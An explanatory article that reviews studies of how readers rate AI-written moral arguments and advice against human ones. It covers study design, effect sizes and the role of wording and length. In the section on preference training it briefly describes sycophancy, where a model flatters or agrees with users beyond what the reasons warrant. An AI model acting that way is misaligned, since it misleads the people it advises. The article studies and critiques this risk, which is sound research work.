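# Why People May Find AI Moral Arguments More Persuasive Than Human Ones, and the Risk of Accepting Them Uncritically

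## What it means for an AI's moral argument to persuade

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. People ask chatbots that run on LLMs, such as ChatGPT and Claude, about right and wrong. In studies where readers rated moral arguments or advice without knowing whether a person or an LLM wrote them, they often rated the LLM's text higher. Researchers disagree about why, and some fear that people who like an LLM's moral advice will also follow it when it is bad.

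Ratings alone cannot show whether the fear is justified, because a person can admire an argument without agreeing with it, and agree with it without acting on it.

### The laptop and the uncle

Someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that a stranger online would pay $300, and asks a chatbot what to do. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used this case to test whether people weigh a chatbot's reasons or simply defer to it. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote four sentences in favour of each option. The reasons given for keeping the promise were trust, integrity, and that the uncle's gratitude would bring the seller more joy than the extra money could. The reasons given for taking the $300 were that it was "a fair market opportunity", that the extra $100 could pay for various things, which were listed, and that the uncle would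 understand.

Each reply combines a moral judgment, a justification and advice. A moral judgment is a verdict that an act is right, wrong, permitted or required, for example that breaking the promise would be wrong. A moral justification gives the reasons for that verdict, here the sentences about trust and integrity. Moral advice recommends what someone ought to do, such as "sell it to your uncle", with or without reasons. A reader can accept the judgment and still think the justification is poor. For instance, the advice to keep the promise rests partly on a prediction that honesty will feel better than money, which is a strange reason for keeping one's word and may not be true.

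Studies of AI moral advice measure four different outcomes.

Perceived quality is how highly readers rate an argument or its author, and a high rating does not show that the argument is sound. Landes and colleagues asked "How good or bad was the advice about the dilemmas?" and asked separately how trustworthy and how reliable the adviser was.

A reader can agree with a moral argument without being persuaded by it. A seller who already meant to keep a promise will agree with a reply that says to keep it, but the reply will have changed nothing. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed people two texts and asked which they agreed with more. That question is also relative, since a reader can agree more with one text while accepting neither.

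An argument or advice persuades a person when it causes them to judge differently. To detect this, researchers must either question the same people before and after they read the advice, or give opposite advice to different groups and compare the average judgments. Landes and colleagues did both in separate studies, recording judgments on a slider from −50 (take the stranger's money) to 50 (sell to the uncle). Comparing groups shows that the advice had an effect, but not whose judgments it changed.

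The last outcome is changed conduct, which in this case means who gets the laptop. An online experiment about an imaginary laptop doesn't measure this, because no participant sells one. In one of their studies, Landes and colleagues also asked participants whether they would follow the adviser's advice, but their answers only show what they intended, and people often don't do what they intend.

### How a language model produces a moral answer

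During training, an LLM guesses the next token (a word or part of a word) in a stretch of text, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers when the guess is off. After enough repetitions, the model has learned a lot about how people write, including about promises, relatives and money. When the seller types a question, the model calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many current models write out their reasoning before the visible answer, but they produce that reasoning in the same way. The same process therefore produces both the verdict and its justification, and a fluent justification doesn't prove that the stated reasons led to the verdict.

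A model that has learned only to continue text makes a poor adviser. Given the question about the uncle, it may well add more questions, as if continuing a forum page, instead of answering. Developers therefore add preference training, which adjusts the model towards answers that human raters score highly. In a common version, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model learns from many of these choices to predict which answer raters would prefer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to give answers that the second model predicts raters would like.

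Raters have no answer key for a moral question like the laptop case, so they can only reward what strikes them as a good answer, which might be a clear one, a considerate one, or one that does not scold. Preference training therefore pushes a model towards answers that seem good to raters, and the answers become sounder only so far as raters can recognise soundness. If raters enjoy hearing that they are right, the training can also encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when the facts or reasons do not warrant it. A psychologist who asks strangers which of two moral arguments is better is asking nearly the same question that the developer asked its raters, so the model will probably do well.

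Different models do not give the same moral answers. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) gave six older chatbots, including GPT-4, 90 short scenes of wrongdoing in five separate rounds. Each chatbot had to rate how wrong the act was and justify the rating in one sentence. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating ranged from 2.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.69 for the Chinese model DeepSeek V-3. Some models were also more consistent between rounds than others. On a measure where 1 is perfect consistency, GPT-4 scored 0.77 and Gemini 0.51. Oliver and colleagues suggest that training texts and safety rules, which vary with the developer's country and values, may explain such differences, but their design could not test this. For the seller, the choice of chatbot can therefore affect the verdict.

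Researchers disagree about whether any of this counts as moral reasoning. Oliver and colleagues say it does not, arguing that the models only predict likely tokens. Aharoni and colleagues describe a charitable view, that LLMs understand information in a meaningful sense, and a sceptical view, that they produce what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, or talk that aims to persuade without regard for truth. The dispute matters for whether anyone should take a chatbot's word for something, but much less for whether its reasons are good, since readers can examine those regardless of who or what wrote them.

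### The Moral Turing Test

The idea of judging a machine's morality against a human's is older than chatbots that can write an essay. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think, which he found too vague, with a game. An observer holds a written conversation with a person and a computer and tries to tell them apart. The computer does well if the observer often fails. Stahl's *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004) describes how *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000), by the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser, applied this idea to ethics. People disagree about what morality demands at least as much as they disagree about what thinking is. Allen, Varner and Zinser hoped to get around this disagreement with a Moral Turing Test, which limits the conversation to morality. If the questioners cannot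 identify the machine more often than chance, it is a moral agent by that criterion.

They saw that such a test favors skill at talking about morality, so they sketched an alternative based on actions. The judge reads paired descriptions of morally significant actions, one performed by a human and the other by a machine, with all identifying details removed. The machine fails if the judge can reliably tell which actions are the machine's.

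A machine can fail this test by behaving better than people do. Suppose it keeps every promise it makes about laptops, while the human sometimes takes the $300. A judge who notices the pattern will soon identify the machine, and under the rules the machine then fails. Being indistinguishable from people is the wrong standard if people often behave badly. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015), in *Issues in robot ethics*, make the related point that a robot people depend on should be less fallible than they are, so matching humans is not enough.

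In the comparative Moral Turing Test, the judge decides whether one agent is less moral than the other instead of identifying the machine. The machine passes if the judge does not rank it below the human, so a machine that stands out for its good conduct now passes easily.

Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that even the version of the moral Turing test about deeds relies on descriptions of actions, and that someone can be very good at calling help a good thing without ever helping anybody. A commenter in the forum thread *Sponsor a "morality turing test" contest* wrote that a psychopath might pass easily. These are strong objections to calling the machine a moral agent, but they matter less if it is only an adviser, because bad people can give good advice.

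For advice, the more serious limit is that the judge's opinion decides the result. This became more important when Aharoni and colleagues adapted the comparative test for the first large blind comparison of AI and human moral arguments. Their participants compared short written explanations of why an act was or was not wrong, whereas Allen, Varner and Zinser had imagined comparing actions. A machine that passes the adapted test has high perceived quality, meaning that readers think its explanations are at least as good as a human's. If most readers share a blind spot, a machine whose prose happens to suit it will also pass.

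### Robbery, funerals and runaway trolleys

Results also depend on the kind of case readers see. Psychologists distinguish moral from conventional transgressions. Moral transgressions usually harm someone, and people judge them wrong everywhere, whatever the authorities say. Conventional transgressions usually harm nobody directly and are wrong only because they break local custom. Aharoni and colleagues used five of each. The moral cases included a man robbing a passerby at gunpoint for drug money and someone shooting a dog. The conventional cases included wearing a T-shirt to a funeral and eating with one's fingers in a restaurant.

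Almost everyone already believes that armed robbery is wrong. Readers who prefer an AI's explanation of why it is wrong are choosing between justifications for a judgment they already hold, so there is almost no room to persuade them. Researchers can learn a good deal from such cases about how people perceive the quality of an explanation, but very little about whether it changes their minds.

Dilemmas leave more room for persuasion, since the person in the story has yet to choose and the reader may be unsure what they should do. In a sacrificial dilemma, harming one person would save several. The best-known example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. An everyday dilemma is an ordinary conflict, often between one's own interest and someone else's. Landes and colleagues took the laptop case from an existing set of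 these, along with others such as whether to skip a birthday party to see a favourite band. They argue that people are far more likely to ask a chatbot about such obligations than about whom to sacrifice. That seems right, and it is a reason to be careful about applying results from sacrificial dilemmas to everyday ones. Few readers have faced anything like the trolley problem, but nearly all have had to decide whether to keep an inconvenient promise.

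### How often people ask

Figures on the use of chatbots for moral advice depend on what each study counts as advice. The most direct study is *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which examines how people rely on AI advisers.

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 of the participants reported how often they asked a chatbot for "advice on personal decisions or dilemmas". 45% said at least a few times a week, and 12% said never. These participants were frequent chatbot users (87% used one for some purpose at least a few times a week), so the figures are weak evidence about the general public. The wording also covers every kind of personal decision, from a job offer to a broken promise, and it is unknown how many of these decisions involved moral questions.

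People in an earlier and more representative sample seemed reluctant. Aharoni and colleagues asked 286 American adults how willing they were to consider asking a chatbot for moral advice, and the average answer was 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, below the midpoint of "somewhat". The two results do not establish a rise over time, because this study asked about willingness to seek moral advice, while the other asked about the habit of seeking personal advice from a very different group of people.

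*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) sorts conversations by whether the user wants ChatGPT as an adviser, an assistant or a companion. Advice here includes cooking, health and money, so a count of adviser conversations would include many that have nothing to do with morality. It would probably also miss some moral questions, since people who treat ChatGPT as a companion often tell it about sensitive personal troubles.

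Two further studies describe how people use chatbots for moral questions, but neither reports how often they do so. In the online discussions behind *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), some people recounted thinking through ethical dilemmas with a chatbot, and several valued the chance to step back from their first emotional reaction. Others doubted that AI should have any part in shaping moral or religious beliefs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with LLMs, describes a group of exchanges in which the chatbot acted as a moral arbiter on spending, dating, careers and similar choices, sometimes over more than 200 turns. Users asked "am I doing the right thing" and responded to the chatbot's verdicts with "you're right" or "I'll do it". These replies express agreement or an intention to act, but a transcript cannot show what the users did afterward.

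### Three conditions for harm

Aharoni and colleagues worry that people may "uncritically accept potentially harmful moral guidance from AI". For that to happen, three conditions must hold together.

The advice must be bad, either because its verdict is bad or because it reaches a defensible verdict through false claims and poor reasons. The model has no information about the uncle, so its assurance that he will understand is a guess, and the advice to take the $300 relies on that guess.

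The reader must not notice the fault. A seller who thinks "you have never met my uncle" has noticed it, and may discount the advice or ask a better question. Someone who notices the fault and takes the money anyway is instead using the chatbot as an excuse.

The advice must also change what the reader does. If the seller was already going to take the $300, they would have broken the promise without the chatbot.

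Because all three are necessary, the risk is the product of three proportions. To use invented numbers, if one reply in ten is bad, readers miss the fault in half of those, and one in five of the readers who miss it act on the advice, then one conversation in a hundred leads to a bad act. That would be a small risk for any one seller, but it would mean many broken promises across millions of users. A high rating in a blind comparison doesn't measure any of the three proportions. It would help estimate the second if the readers had been rating bad advice, but an explanation of why armed robbery is wrong is not bad advice.

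## How readers rate AI and human moral arguments when the author is hidden

The claim that people prefer AI moral arguments to human ones comes mainly from an experiment by Aharoni and colleagues, which compared arguments by GPT-4 with arguments by American undergraduates. Researchers have since tested stronger human authors, newer models and less clear-cut cases, and some found a smaller advantage for the AI or none.

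### Ten pairs of passages

Aharoni and colleagues collected their human passages from 68 students in an introductory philosophy course. The students read ten short descriptions of transgressions, including the robbery and the T-shirt at the funeral, and explained "in a few sentences" why each act was or was not wrong. Two trained raters then picked the best answers. Each answer had to be at least 150 characters long, address the question and give at least one moral reason. The raters also considered its overall quality and how much they agreed with it.

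GPT-4's answers to the same questions were at first much longer, so the researchers told it to be direct and to stay under 600 characters. They used its first reply to each question. Its passages still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students'. The researchers corrected the grammar of both sets and cut phrases such as "In my opinion", which opened almost all of GPT-4's answers.

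In the robbery case, where the man wants money for drugs, the student wrote that "he robbed a hard-working person of their money just to feed his addiction". GPT-4 called the act "a violation of the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy" and added that it perpetuates "a cycle of addiction and harm". Both passages condemn the harm to the victim and mention the addiction. GPT-4 names a right, which sounds more like a principle. The student calls the victim hard-working, a detail that isn't in the description and is irrelevant, since robbing a lazy person is also wrong. GPT-4's passage is probably better, but writing it didn't require much moral insight.

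Of the 363 people who agreed to take the survey, 64 did not finish it and 13 failed an attention or comprehension check, which left 286 to analyze. (The abstract gives 299, which matches the number who finished.) The sample resembled the adult US population in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants saw each pair of passages side by side and answered ten questions, nine about perceived quality, such as "Which responder is more morally virtuous?", and one about agreement. For each question, they chose one of the passages or "no preference". The survey had not yet mentioned AI when the researchers asked who might have written the passages, and 153 people said undergraduates while only seven guessed a machine.

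### How strong the preference was

For each question, a participant's answer on each pair scored −1 if they chose GPT-4, +1 if they chose the student, and 0 if they had no preference. Totals across the ten pairs could therefore range from −10 to +10. The researchers reversed the scores for bias and emotionality so that a negative number is always in GPT-4's favour.

The average score for agreement was −2.10. A participant with that score who never chose "no preference" would have agreed more with GPT-4 in 6.05 of the 10 pairs and more with the student in 3.95, a difference of 2.10. Ties lower both numbers equally, so someone who had no preference in four pairs would have agreed more with GPT-4 in about four and more with the student in about two. The table applies the same calculation to all ten questions.

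| Question | Mean score | Pairs won by GPT-4 out of ten, if there were no ties |
|---|---|---|
| More intelligent | −2.96 | 6.5 |
| More rational | −2.40 | 6.2 |
| Agree with more | −2.10 | 6.1 |
| More trustworthy | −1.54 | 5.8 |
| More virtuous | −1.17 | 5.6 |
| More fair | −1.12 | 5.6 |
| Better person | −1.08 | 5.5 |
| Less emotional | −0.34 | 5.2 |
| Less biased | −0.21 | 5.1 |
| More compassionate | 0.01 | 5.0 |

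Intelligence and rationality show the largest gaps, and compassion shows none. The small differences in emotionality and bias could be due to chance once one allows for the number of tests. The gaps for virtue, fairness and being a better person are less than half as large as the gap for intelligence, so participants thought GPT-4's passages came from a cleverer author more than from a more moral one. (They also leaned towards GPT-4 more on the moral transgressions than on the conventional ones.)

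Aharoni and colleagues describe the effect as large (r = 0.64 for the average of the ten scores). This figure measures how consistently participants leaned towards GPT-4, not how far they leaned. It comes from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks participants by how far their score lies from zero and then compares the ranks of people who favoured GPT-4 with the ranks of people who favoured the students. The effect size is the test's z-value divided by the square root of the number of participants (10.88/√286 = 0.64). If every participant had favoured GPT-4 in six pairs and the student in four, every score would be −2 and r would be 1, the largest possible value, although nobody had more than a mild preference. The median overall score of −1.40 is a better measure of how far participants leaned, and is equivalent to 5.7 pairs to 4.3 without ties.

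GPT-4's leads on seven of the ten questions were not seven independent results, because readers' answers to the ten questions tended to go together (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.82). This is what one would expect if readers formed a general impression of each passage and let it influence all their answers. A few lines about a robbery give readers very little basis for judging which author is the better person.

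### Spotting the machine

Participants did not learn until after these ratings that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair. They then went through the pairs again and guessed which passage was the chatbot's. Aharoni and colleagues had predicted that they would do no better than chance, but the guesses were right about 71% of the time across the ten pairs, and 80.1% of participants were right more than half the time. They did best on a case about trying on a shirt in a store (82%) and worst on one about setting a fire (58%), the only pair for which the researchers could not rule out luck.

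GPT-4 therefore failed the original Moral Turing Test but passed the comparative one. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have identified GPT-4 by the quality of its passages. But they may have relied on more superficial clues, since 70% said the passages differed in word choice and just as many mentioned length. Results vary across studies. In *A moral Turing test*, participants often struggled to tell human justifications from AI ones.

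The participants' guesses about authorship do not undermine their earlier ratings, because almost none of them had suspected a machine while rating the arguments. The guesses do raise doubt about whether the experiment would work today. The participants had rarely talked to a chatbot in the previous month, and people who use one every day might recognise its prose without a warning, even with the author's name hidden.

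### Against a newspaper ethicist

Danica Dillion, Debanjan Mondal, Niket Tandon and Kurt Gray ran two studies, the second of which compared AI with a professional, a more demanding test than a comparison with a student in an introductory course. In the first study, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 US adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model than GPT-4, and by other participants. The adults rated the model's explanations as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and agreed with them more often, but the differences were small.

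In the second study, Dillion and colleagues used 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' letters. Nine hundred participants rated his advice and GPT-4o's. They rated GPT-4o's as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but not more nuanced. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes the AI's lead over both ordinary Americans and the expert as slight. Both studies measured perceived quality, and the first also measured agreement.

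In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out a flaw in the second study. GPT-4o's training data covered the dates of at least some of the columns, so it may have included Appiah's answers. If GPT-4o drew on his arguments, the study does not show that it can match him.

Meincke and colleagues avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas that the *Times* published after GPT-4's release. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example to follow, so that style would matter less. Their raters were 17 experts (academics and clergy), 69 business students at the Wharton School and 100 people recruited online, none of whom knew which advice came from a machine.

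Some of these raters scored one piece of advice at a time for usefulness, from 1 to 7. GPT-4 scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.48, which is consistent with a small advantage for either. Other raters read both pieces of advice and picked GPT-4's as more useful in 57% of cases. In a later, larger experiment, 212 people who did not know who wrote the advice picked GPT-4's 53.7% of the time, and their ratings of the two authors' advice did not differ significantly.

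Readers preferred GPT-4 to Appiah, one of the best-known living ethicists, by nearly the same margin as they preferred it to undergraduates. The questions, cases and instructions were different, so the margins are not strictly comparable. But if ratings closely tracked the quality of moral reasoning, Appiah would probably have done much better than a student in an introductory course.

Meincke and colleagues cite an earlier study, from 2023, in which Howe and others found that participants viewed ChatGPT's advice more favourably than advice from several professional newspaper columnists, including The Ethicist. The participants could not tell which advice came from ChatGPT.

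### Messier cases and newer models

The AI's advantage also depends on how much of the moral analysis the researchers have already done in writing the case. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each author, human or AI, had to list the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and note what further information would help. Raters compared two authors at a time on each of these five tasks. The questions referred to both authors as "participants", even when one was a model.

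The first experiment used 12 cases from published research. Kilov and colleagues asked 22 people online to respond and kept the best of the four to six answers to each case. No model did worse than these people on any task, and GPT-4o did better on four of the five. GPT-4o's largest lead was a log-odds difference of 0.33, for identifying the relevant features. This means raters would prefer its list to the human one about 58% of the time (1/(1 + e^−0.33) ≈ 0.58), which is close to the margins in the studies with students and with Appiah.

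Kilov and colleagues suspected that these cases were too easy. The cases might have been in the models' training data, and they contained only relevant facts. For a second experiment, they took narratives from an unpublished collection, removed morally loaded words and added irrelevant facts. They also recruited professional philosophers as authors.

This time no model did significantly better than ordinary people at identifying what mattered, and three did worse. On the same conversion, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win 41% of comparisons with people, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash 45% and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 47%. GPT-4o, o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 were about level with people. None of the models differed significantly from people in giving reasons or drawing conclusions, but Gemini was better than people at spotting missing information.

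This is good evidence that part of the AI's usual advantage comes from being tested on tidy cases. The size of that part is uncertain, because the second experiment also used new cases and mostly British raters instead of mostly North American ones. Each set had only 12 cases. Still, the messy cases are closer to what people type into a chatbot. Someone selling a laptop to an uncle may mention its battery, the stranger's spelling and an old family quarrel, and the chatbot must work out which of these matters.

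The British raters also provide some evidence from outside the United States, but nearly all of the raters in both experiments lived in Britain, North America or Australia. Readers elsewhere may have different standards for a good moral argument.

*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares people with a newer model, GPT-5. The researchers added two options, a compromise and a way of reframing the problem, to each of 307 two-option dilemmas. People with graduate training wrote the additions for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. Participants chose one of the added options 60.4% of the time when a person had written them and 62.2% of the time when GPT-5 had. These figures measure which action people favour, not how good they think an argument is. The comparison is also loose, because no dilemma had additions from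 both a person and GPT-5, and the researchers filtered GPT-5's suggestions.

In separate tests on the same dilemmas, Choi and colleagues found that suggestions from GPT-5 and two other recent models generally beat human-written suggestions in pairwise comparisons. Expert-based evaluations also rated the AI suggestions higher on structure and ethics, though the AI suggestions had weaknesses in practical feasibility. So a newer model's suggestions can win direct comparisons of quality and still have no visible advantage when people simply choose what to do.

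### Who should write the human answers

"Human" has meant something different in almost every one of these studies, and others tend to leave out the difference when they report them. Dolan (2024), in *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*, described the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues, in which the human answers were short explanations by students, not advice.

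That experiment favoured the humans in one respect. Two raters chose each student passage as the best of the answers from up to 68 people, while GPT-4 had one attempt. Aharoni and colleagues reply that training had already selected GPT-4's answers, which is fair, given how preference training works. But even the best student answers were written quickly. The students had ten cases to get through, with a few sentences for each, and little reason to revise. A person who spent an afternoon on one case might do much better.

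Appiah certainly put effort into his advice, but he writes for a newspaper, so he has to interest people who will never face the letter writer's problem. The raters in the study by Meincke and colleagues judged how useful the advice was, and they may have rated him lower for things that make the column worth reading.

The fair comparison depends on what one wants to know. Someone deciding whether to consult a chatbot should compare it with whoever they would otherwise ask. The laptop seller might ask a sister, who knows whether the uncle needs the money and remembers how he reacted the last time someone let him down. She can also ask questions before she answers. Blind comparisons remove both advantages, because each author sees the same written case and replies once. The ratings may therefore understate how useful human advisers are, even when those advisers write less well than a chatbot.

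The claim that LLMs reason as well as experts needs a different test, in which trained ethicists and models do the same task with enough time. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, came closest to giving both the same task. They used MoReBench, a collection of dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of points that a good analysis should cover. Earlier researchers had scored models' essays against these checklists, with disappointing results. Zhu and Lazar objected that essays and checklists are different tasks, since nobody puts every relevant point into an essay. When they asked models to write checklists too, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89% of the philosophers' points, against 71% in its essays. In a wider comparison of 11 models, points that only the model made outnumbered points that only the philosopher made by 2.26 to 1.

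Zhu and Lazar conclude that LLMs are much better at moral reasoning than sceptics believe. They make a strong case that the earlier scores were too low. Their own scores are harder to interpret, because an AI judge decided whether two points matched and because Llama 3.1 8B scored 86%, while Google's far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84%. If such a small model does that well, the test probably measures breadth of knowledge more than judgment. Zhu and Lazar also write that moral reasoning is not a matter of listing as many considerations as possible.

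### What raters can judge

In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, calls the moral reasoning of LLMs "way better than the moral reasoning of an average human". His reason is that an LLM has learned from far more books and social situations than any person could. Blind ratings seem to support him, but only if raters can recognise better reasoning.

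Readers can probably tell which moral argument is better in simple cases. Most people would notice an explanation that misses the point or contradicts itself, and readers who preferred GPT-4's explanation of the robbery had a decent reason. Expert advice on a hard dilemma is harder to judge. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that an evaluator who reads quickly might have legitimate reasons for rejecting an answer to which Appiah had given "long and earnest thought", but he thinks it wrong to assume that the average opinion of such evaluators is more reliable than Appiah's.

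The second experiment by Kilov and colleagues gives his worry some support. Raters did not place the professional philosophers significantly above ordinary people on any of the five tasks. The philosophers' best result, for drawing conclusions, corresponds to winning about 52% of comparisons. Philosophers may be no better than anyone else at everyday moral problems, in which case matching an expert is less impressive than it sounds. Or they may be better in ways that raters cannot see, in which case matching an expert's ratings does not show expertise. Kilov and colleagues favour the first explanation, but their data do not show which is correct.

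Raters also often disagreed with each other. On average, about 73% of those who compared the same two answers chose the more popular one. Kilov and colleagues consider this good consistency, but the average would be about 64% even if the eight people planned for each comparison had chosen at random.

Expert raters would be a natural remedy, and the panel in the study by Meincke and colleagues comes closest. Its members chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's 55.5% of the time. However, only 11 members chose between the two, and the confidence interval, about 34% to 75%, is too wide to show whether experts clearly prefer Appiah, clearly prefer GPT-4 or have no preference.

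Replacing human raters with AI judges can bias the results toward AI-written text. Choi and colleagues gave 15 LLMs the same choices as their human participants. On average, the models chose an added option 41% of the time when a person had written it and 82% of the time when GPT-5 had, while people showed almost no difference on the same dilemmas. The models may simply favor the way other models write.

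Human readers may also respond more to the writing than to the reasons. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, makes this argument. Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers behind the comparison with Appiah, told Scientific American that a persuasive adviser can persuade people that the advice is good.

More ratings of the same kind will not establish how well LLMs reason. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the ethical competence of LLMs and found that most checked whether models match human judgments on carefully prepared cases. This standard cannot show whether a model reasons better than people or shares their mistakes. A more informative test would give raters pairs of arguments, one with a known fault such as a false claim or a missing stakeholder, and count how often they rate the faulty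 one lower.

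## Wording, length and tone as explanations of the preference

In November 2025, Warren, Nichols, Petersen, Shalin and Almor published a reply to Aharoni and colleagues in *Scientific Reports*, titled *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*. If Warren and colleagues are right, participants who preferred GPT-4's explanations did so because of their style, and would have rated the same reasons lower in plainer words.

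In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) summarise the reply as suggesting that specialised language and "advanced psycholinguistic features" incline people to see an artificial author as morally superior. Psycholinguistic features are measurable properties of words and sentences, such as how common or abstract a word is, that affect how people read them. GPT-4's phrase about the robbery victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy" is a fair example of such language. It sounds like the work of someone who has studied law or philosophy, whereas a plainer version would be that people should be able to walk home without being robbed.

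An educated tone might raise moral ratings by making the writer seem more intelligent. GPT-4's lead over the students was largest in ratings of intelligence. In a survey by Liew and colleagues, 758 people imagined asking an LLM about moral dilemmas, and those who thought LLMs more intelligent also tended to think them more moral. This is only a correlation, and it concerns imagined advice.

The title of the reply makes a causal claim that the original experiment's ratings alone cannot establish. GPT-4's passages and the students' could differ in both reasons and wording, so either could explain a difference in ratings. GPT-4's passages were also about a quarter longer. Aharoni and Nahmias answered the reply in the same journal. Liew and colleagues cite that answer, along with the original experiment, for the view that sophisticated language and structure may make an LLM seem more intelligent.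 If Liew and colleagues represent the answer correctly, both sides accept that wording matters and disagree about how much.

### Moral words and a positive tone

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared the language of GPT-4o's advice with that of Appiah's and found that GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language. According to The Decoder, this could explain part of GPT-4o's higher ratings but was not the only factor.

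A positive tone can make advice more pleasant to read without improving the reasoning. Moral words are harder to dismiss as style, because a reply that calls an option "unfair" may include a moral consideration that the other reply leaves out.

*Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) also found more moral language in an LLM's writing than in people's. It compared the texts of arguments from an experiment at Anthropic, in which people rated their agreement with a claim, read an argument for it and rated their agreement again. The 56 claims were mostly about policy, such as whether shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat. The change in ratings measured persuasion, and arguments by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus were about as persuasive as those by people.

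| Average per argument | Claude 3 Opus | Human authors |
|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty (US school grade) | 13.26 | 12.16 |
| Variety of vocabulary (perplexity) | 111.39 | 102.69 |
| Moral words | 12.09 | 9.91 |
| Emotional tone (above 0 is positive) | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Perplexity here measures how evenly a text uses different words. A text that used 111 different words equally often would score 111. Claude's arguments had harder sentences, a more varied vocabulary and about a fifth more moral words than the human arguments, but the same emotional tone. "Dignity" appeared 60 times in Claude's arguments and 9 times in the human ones, and "suffering" appeared 111 times compared with 9. The human arguments used "love" and "country" more often.

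The published significance tests overstate how certain these gaps are. Carrasco-Farré analysed 672 records for Claude, but 56 claims and four sets of instructions would yield only 224 different arguments. Every word count he reports is a multiple of three, so each argument probably appears once for each of three readers. Longer texts also tend to contain more moral words and more varied vocabulary, so differences in length could account for some of the gaps.

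If moral words persuade, Claude's arguments should have been more persuasive than the human ones, but they were not. Perhaps moral language improves what readers think of a text without changing what they think about the issue. That would fit both studies, since Dillion and colleagues measured perceived quality. But their study used personal advice, while Carrasco-Farré's used policy arguments. Carrasco-Farré also did not test whether arguments with more moral words changed readers' views more, and he says he has not shown a causal link.

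### Why harder text did not persuade less

The psychological theory of processing fluency would predict that Claude's arguments do worse. According to the theory, people mistake the ease of taking in information for a quality of the information itself, so text that is easier to read seems truer and more likeable. Carrasco-Farré cites several studies in which simpler writing was more persuasive.

His measure of difficulty was the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs:

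grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

"The cat sat on the mat" has six words of one syllable each, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade level is 2.34 + 11.8 − 15.59 = −1.45, below the first year of school. Carrasco-Farré contrasts it with a 20-word sentence about a cat "exhibiting typical feline behavior", which has 42 syllables and scores at grade 17. If text is more convincing when it is easier to read, as a simple fluency account holds, the second sentence should be less convincing than the first, and Claude's arguments, which are also harder to read, should be less convincing too.

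The difference in the arguments themselves was much smaller, though. At the same number of syllables per word, 1.1 grades equals about three extra words per sentence (1.1/0.39 ≈ 2.8), which would hardly trouble most adults. The formula also ignores much of what makes prose easy to follow, such as whether the points come in a sensible order, whether each sentence leads to the next, and whether mistakes make the reader stop. An LLM's argument may therefore get a harder grade than a person's and still feel easier to read. Carrasco-Farré's results contradict the simpler idea that short words and short sentences are always more persuasive, but they don't contradict the theory itself, because he did not measure how easy readers found the texts.

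Carrasco-Farré suggests that harder text may make an argument less persuasive while moral language makes up for the loss, so that Claude persuades about as well as people do. He also suggests that readers may take the effort of reading as a sign that the argument has substance. *How Persuasive Could LLMs Be?* (2025) takes up this second idea, suggesting that the mental engagement AI text requires may make it more effective. Both explanations are possible, but the second makes the fluency theory hard to test, because a text's persuasiveness could then be put down to either its ease or its difficulty. A testable version would have to predict when readers will enjoy the effort and when they will give up.

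According to the elaboration likelihood model, an older theory of persuasion that Carrasco-Farré also discusses, people who are motivated to think carefully respond to the strength of an argument, while others rely on cues such as its moral tone. The model therefore predicts that style matters most to readers with no stake in the question, such as paid participants rating explanations of why robbery is wrong. Someone with a real dilemma has more reason to pay attention, so blind comparisons could exaggerate how much style influences the people who most need good advice.

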